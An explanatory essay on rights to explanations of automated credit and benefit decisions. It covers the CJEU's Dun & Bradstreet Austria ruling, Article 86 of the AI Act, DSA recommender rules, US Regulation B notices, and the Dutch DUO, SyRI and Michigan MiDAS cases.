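The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. Companies must provide such an explanation even when their systems are complex.

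The company's remark about equal weighting was not enough, and the expert's formula would not have been an explanation by itself either. The judges also said that the company has to explain any difference between the assessment that the operator used and the score that CK received.

### What the explanation has to explain

As an example, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in the data taken into account "would have led to a different result". This is a counterfactual explanation, and it describes a cause of the output.

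Suppose a company gives one point for each year at the current address and ten points to anyone aged 30 or over, and a customer needs 15 points to pass. A 27-year-old who has lived at the same address for six years has six points and fails. The company could truthfully say that, if nothing else in the record changed, the customer would need nine more years at the address to pass. But as advice on how long to wait, this is six years too long, because after three more years there the customer will be 30 and have 19 points, nine for the address and ten for age.

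It also gives no reason to believe that staying at one address makes people pay their bills. People who move often may have insecure jobs, and that may be what affects payment. The ruling does not oblige a company to investigate this, since "procedure" and "principles" refer to how the company processed the data. The ruling would also apply to a score from a clustering program or an anomaly detector, because it does not depend on how the system was trained.

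The judges wrote that the Vienna court "could" accept the information in their example, which leaves room for other forms of explanation. Radtke thinks counterfactuals may suit many other cases, but notes that the remark came in a case where a good score had led to a refusal. He also suggests that a company could give people limited access to the decision-making tool. This resembles the limited queries that Huang and Grote proposed, though the judges did not require such access.

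The stated purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. Being told a cause of the output can help them do this if it exposes a wrong entry, and the CJEU pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people check the entries. Together, the two rights would help someone like Aisha, whose bank had overstated her debts. They give less help to someone who thinks a correct entry is irrelevant to whether they will pay, because that person has to find evidence of this elsewhere.

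### Whether the explanation has to be accurate

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the ruling could calm people without helping them contest decisions. Companies choose and write the explanations and have an interest in avoiding responsibility for mistakes. Explanation methods can also give contradictory accounts of the same opaque model. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, and would prefer to require models simple enough to explain reliably.

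This goes a little too far as a reading of the law, because an invented account would not describe the principles "actually applied", and the judges expressly required an explanation of the difference between CK's two results. It is more convincing as a description of what people can do in practice. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check its accuracy, and the judges' answer did not require this. Without the formula or a way to rerun the system, she would have to persuade an authority or a court to check the information for her.

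A similar procedure applies to trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. Metikoš expects companies to use this weighing to cause delays, since the authorities are already overloaded. Even without it, more than five years passed in CK's case between the final Austrian decision and the CJEU's ruling, although the CJEU spent over a year of that time waiting for its own judgment in a related case.

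The ruling did not end her dispute either. The press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the national court has to resolve the dispute itself and that the CJEU's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

The related case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the CJEU ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. A bureau therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that it only calculates the score and the lender decides.

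If a benefits office stops payments whenever an anomaly score is high, Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply even if an official nominally signs off on the decision. If the office only uses the score to choose files for an investigator to examine afresh, the article probably does not apply, and the claimant may have no right under it to learn why the office chose their file.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

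The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because its right to an explanation is not limited to solely automated decisions. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

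The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure systems. The list includes systems for recruitment, education, creditworthiness, and pricing in life and health insurance. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Film recommendation systems are not on the list.

The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role could be very useful to a claimant, who might learn that an official had looked only at the score. But the article does not mention error rates, causes, or a right to test the system. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because the ruling on CK's contract gave the GDPR right a broad scope, Radtke expects the AI Act's right to matter mainly for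 explaining the system's role.

It is not entirely clear from what date people can use this right, which is set out in Article 86. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026, the date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

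However, the right applies only if a system is "high-risk", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that the right applies to no system until December 2027.

The rule for existing systems strengthens this argument. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the amended text sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030. So Article 86 formally applies, but probably few people, if any, can rely on it in December 2026. A claimant who wants an explanation now has a better chance under the GDPR.

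### What platforms must disclose about recommendations

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms that use recommender systems to describe the "main parameters" of those systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must state which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

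The description required by Article 27 gives the causes of the output only in general terms. A platform might disclose that viewing history counts more than location. Every user gets the same text, so nobody learns from it that watching films A and B put film R at the top of their own list. Finding that out would take a test on that person's history, and Article 27 does not require such a test.

The rule exempts recommenders run by most small companies and applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store and publish material for their users. It covers a video-sharing site but generally not a streaming service that offers only films it has licensed. A viewer would also rarely have a claim under Article 22 over a film suggestion, because such suggestions seldom have a significant effect.

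### American credit notices

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required a lender that turns down a credit application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the necessary score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B clearly separates the two kinds of cause. A lender must disclose the factors that actually lowered the score, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

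The commentary also offers methods for choosing the reasons, and they can disagree. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 5 for length of credit history:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
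|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Credit history | 5 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 17 |

With the first method, the main reason is the short credit history, and with the second it is income. Both answers describe the same score correctly. They differ because explaining a low score requires a comparison, and the rule lets the lender choose which one to use.

The American notice is more definite than the GDPR right as the CJEU interprets it. It must follow every refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision, and it must name specific factors. But naming a factor such as "income" doesn't tell applicants how much more income they would have needed. Regulation B also contains no general right to contest the refusal, although the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports.

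### The Dutch student grant checks

Some of the most successful challenges have relied on discrimination law, which may not require an explanation of an individual score. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant than those who live at home. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, checks whether students live where they say and demands repayment and a fine from those it catches. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a risk profile to choose whom to check.

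The profile scored students on three criteria, giving higher scores to those who were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents. Staff then chose from the high scorers, and many of these students received a home visit. DUO had built the profile largely on its staff's experience, so it was not unsupervised learning, or machine learning in the usual sense. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so a scoring rule written by hand might not count as one.

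The profile did not include students' origins, but in 2023 lawyers told Dutch journalists that nearly all the students they had defended against these accusations had a migration background. This was weak evidence about the profile, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. Figures from Statistics Netherlands later showed that students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores and been checked by DUO more often than students of Dutch origin.

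The minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November 2024, the government set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students. It was repaying them because of how DUO had selected them, so they did not each have to prove where they had been living.

### Clustering as an audit

Unsupervised learning did play a part in this case, on the side of the auditors. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues worked with DUO and examined data on more than 250,000 students. They wanted to know whether clustering can reveal unequal treatment when an organisation holds no data on ethnicity or origin, as privacy law often ensures. In outline, the method works like this:

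1. Choose an outcome to examine, such as a high risk score.
2. Using part of the data, repeatedly split the students into groups with similar characteristics, looking for groups in which the outcome is unusually common.
3. Using the rest of the data, test whether the outcome is still more common in those groups, with a stricter standard of proof because there are several groups to test.

The third step guards against patterns that the search itself creates. If DUO had assigned high scores by tossing a coin, a search through enough groups would still find one in which, say, 60% of students had high scores. Among the students held back for testing, about 50% of that group would have high scores.

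The tool found the disparity between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin that was already known from the national statistics. A cluster of young vocational students who live near their parents is bound to have high scores, because the scoring criteria are age, type of education and distance from parents. Without outside data such as the national statistics, an auditor could not tell that students with a migration background are over-represented in that cluster. Holstege and colleagues describe the results as a starting point for assessment by human experts, and their simulations show how the tool can mislead.

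Even knowing the full disparity doesn't explain why it arose. Suppose that 40% of one group of students and 20% of another live near their parents, and that an office checks everyone who does. Students in the first group are then twice as likely to be checked. More of them may live near their parents because rents are high elsewhere, because they look after relatives, or because they never moved out. Any of these explanations could produce the same percentages. To find out whether the groups differ in misuse, the office would have to check a random sample of each.

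The law does not require the affected students to prove which of these explanations is correct. In European equality law, a neutral criterion that puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the institution can show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants, as well as older ones, had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to establish the reason.

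An association is therefore enough to require the institution to justify itself, and the institution must then answer the causal question. DUO would have needed evidence that its criteria identified misuse well enough to justify the unequal burden. Requiring this justification is the strongest legal use of an unsupervised pattern that the case suggests. It worked because the claim was about how a group was treated. Such a pattern can't establish whether a particular student lived at the address on the form.

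### Automated fraud findings in Michigan and a secret risk model

In other disputes, institutions treated a software flag as proof. From 2013 to 2015, the US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent questionnaires to people whose records did not match. If they didn't answer in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without human review. The state later examined more than 22,000 of these findings and reversed about 93%.

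One source of error in MiDAS was a rule that spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. The rule would assign them $500 for every week, so they would appear to have worked while claiming. The mismatch is a real cause of the flag, but the rule created it and the claimant did nothing wrong. As with DUO, people had written the rules, so MiDAS was not an unsupervised system, although newspapers often called it an algorithm that detected fraud.

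Grant Bauserman was among those the agency wrongly accused. To overturn the finding, he needed correct facts about when he had earned his money. The agency eventually withdrew the finding, but by then it had taken his tax refunds. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed him and other claimants to seek damages for the lack of due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The damages claim concerned the procedure, because the state had taken property without giving people a fair chance to respond.

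Such reports show that these failures happen, and official reviews can show how. They can't be used to estimate how often flags are wrong elsewhere, because people who never learn of a flag, or who give up contesting it early, seldom appear in them. The 93% figure covers only findings that no human had reviewed. Reports also tend to omit how a system was built, and well-documented disputes over purely unsupervised anomaly detectors are hard to find. This may mean that institutions rarely act on anomaly scores alone, or that the people affected can't tell what kind of system flagged them.

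SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to find people at higher risk of committing benefit fraud. Civil society groups challenged the law behind it in court. The government replied that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague said it could not check the government's description of the system. It struck down the rules for violating the right to private life, partly because people had no way of knowing that SyRI had flagged them or of defending themselves against it.
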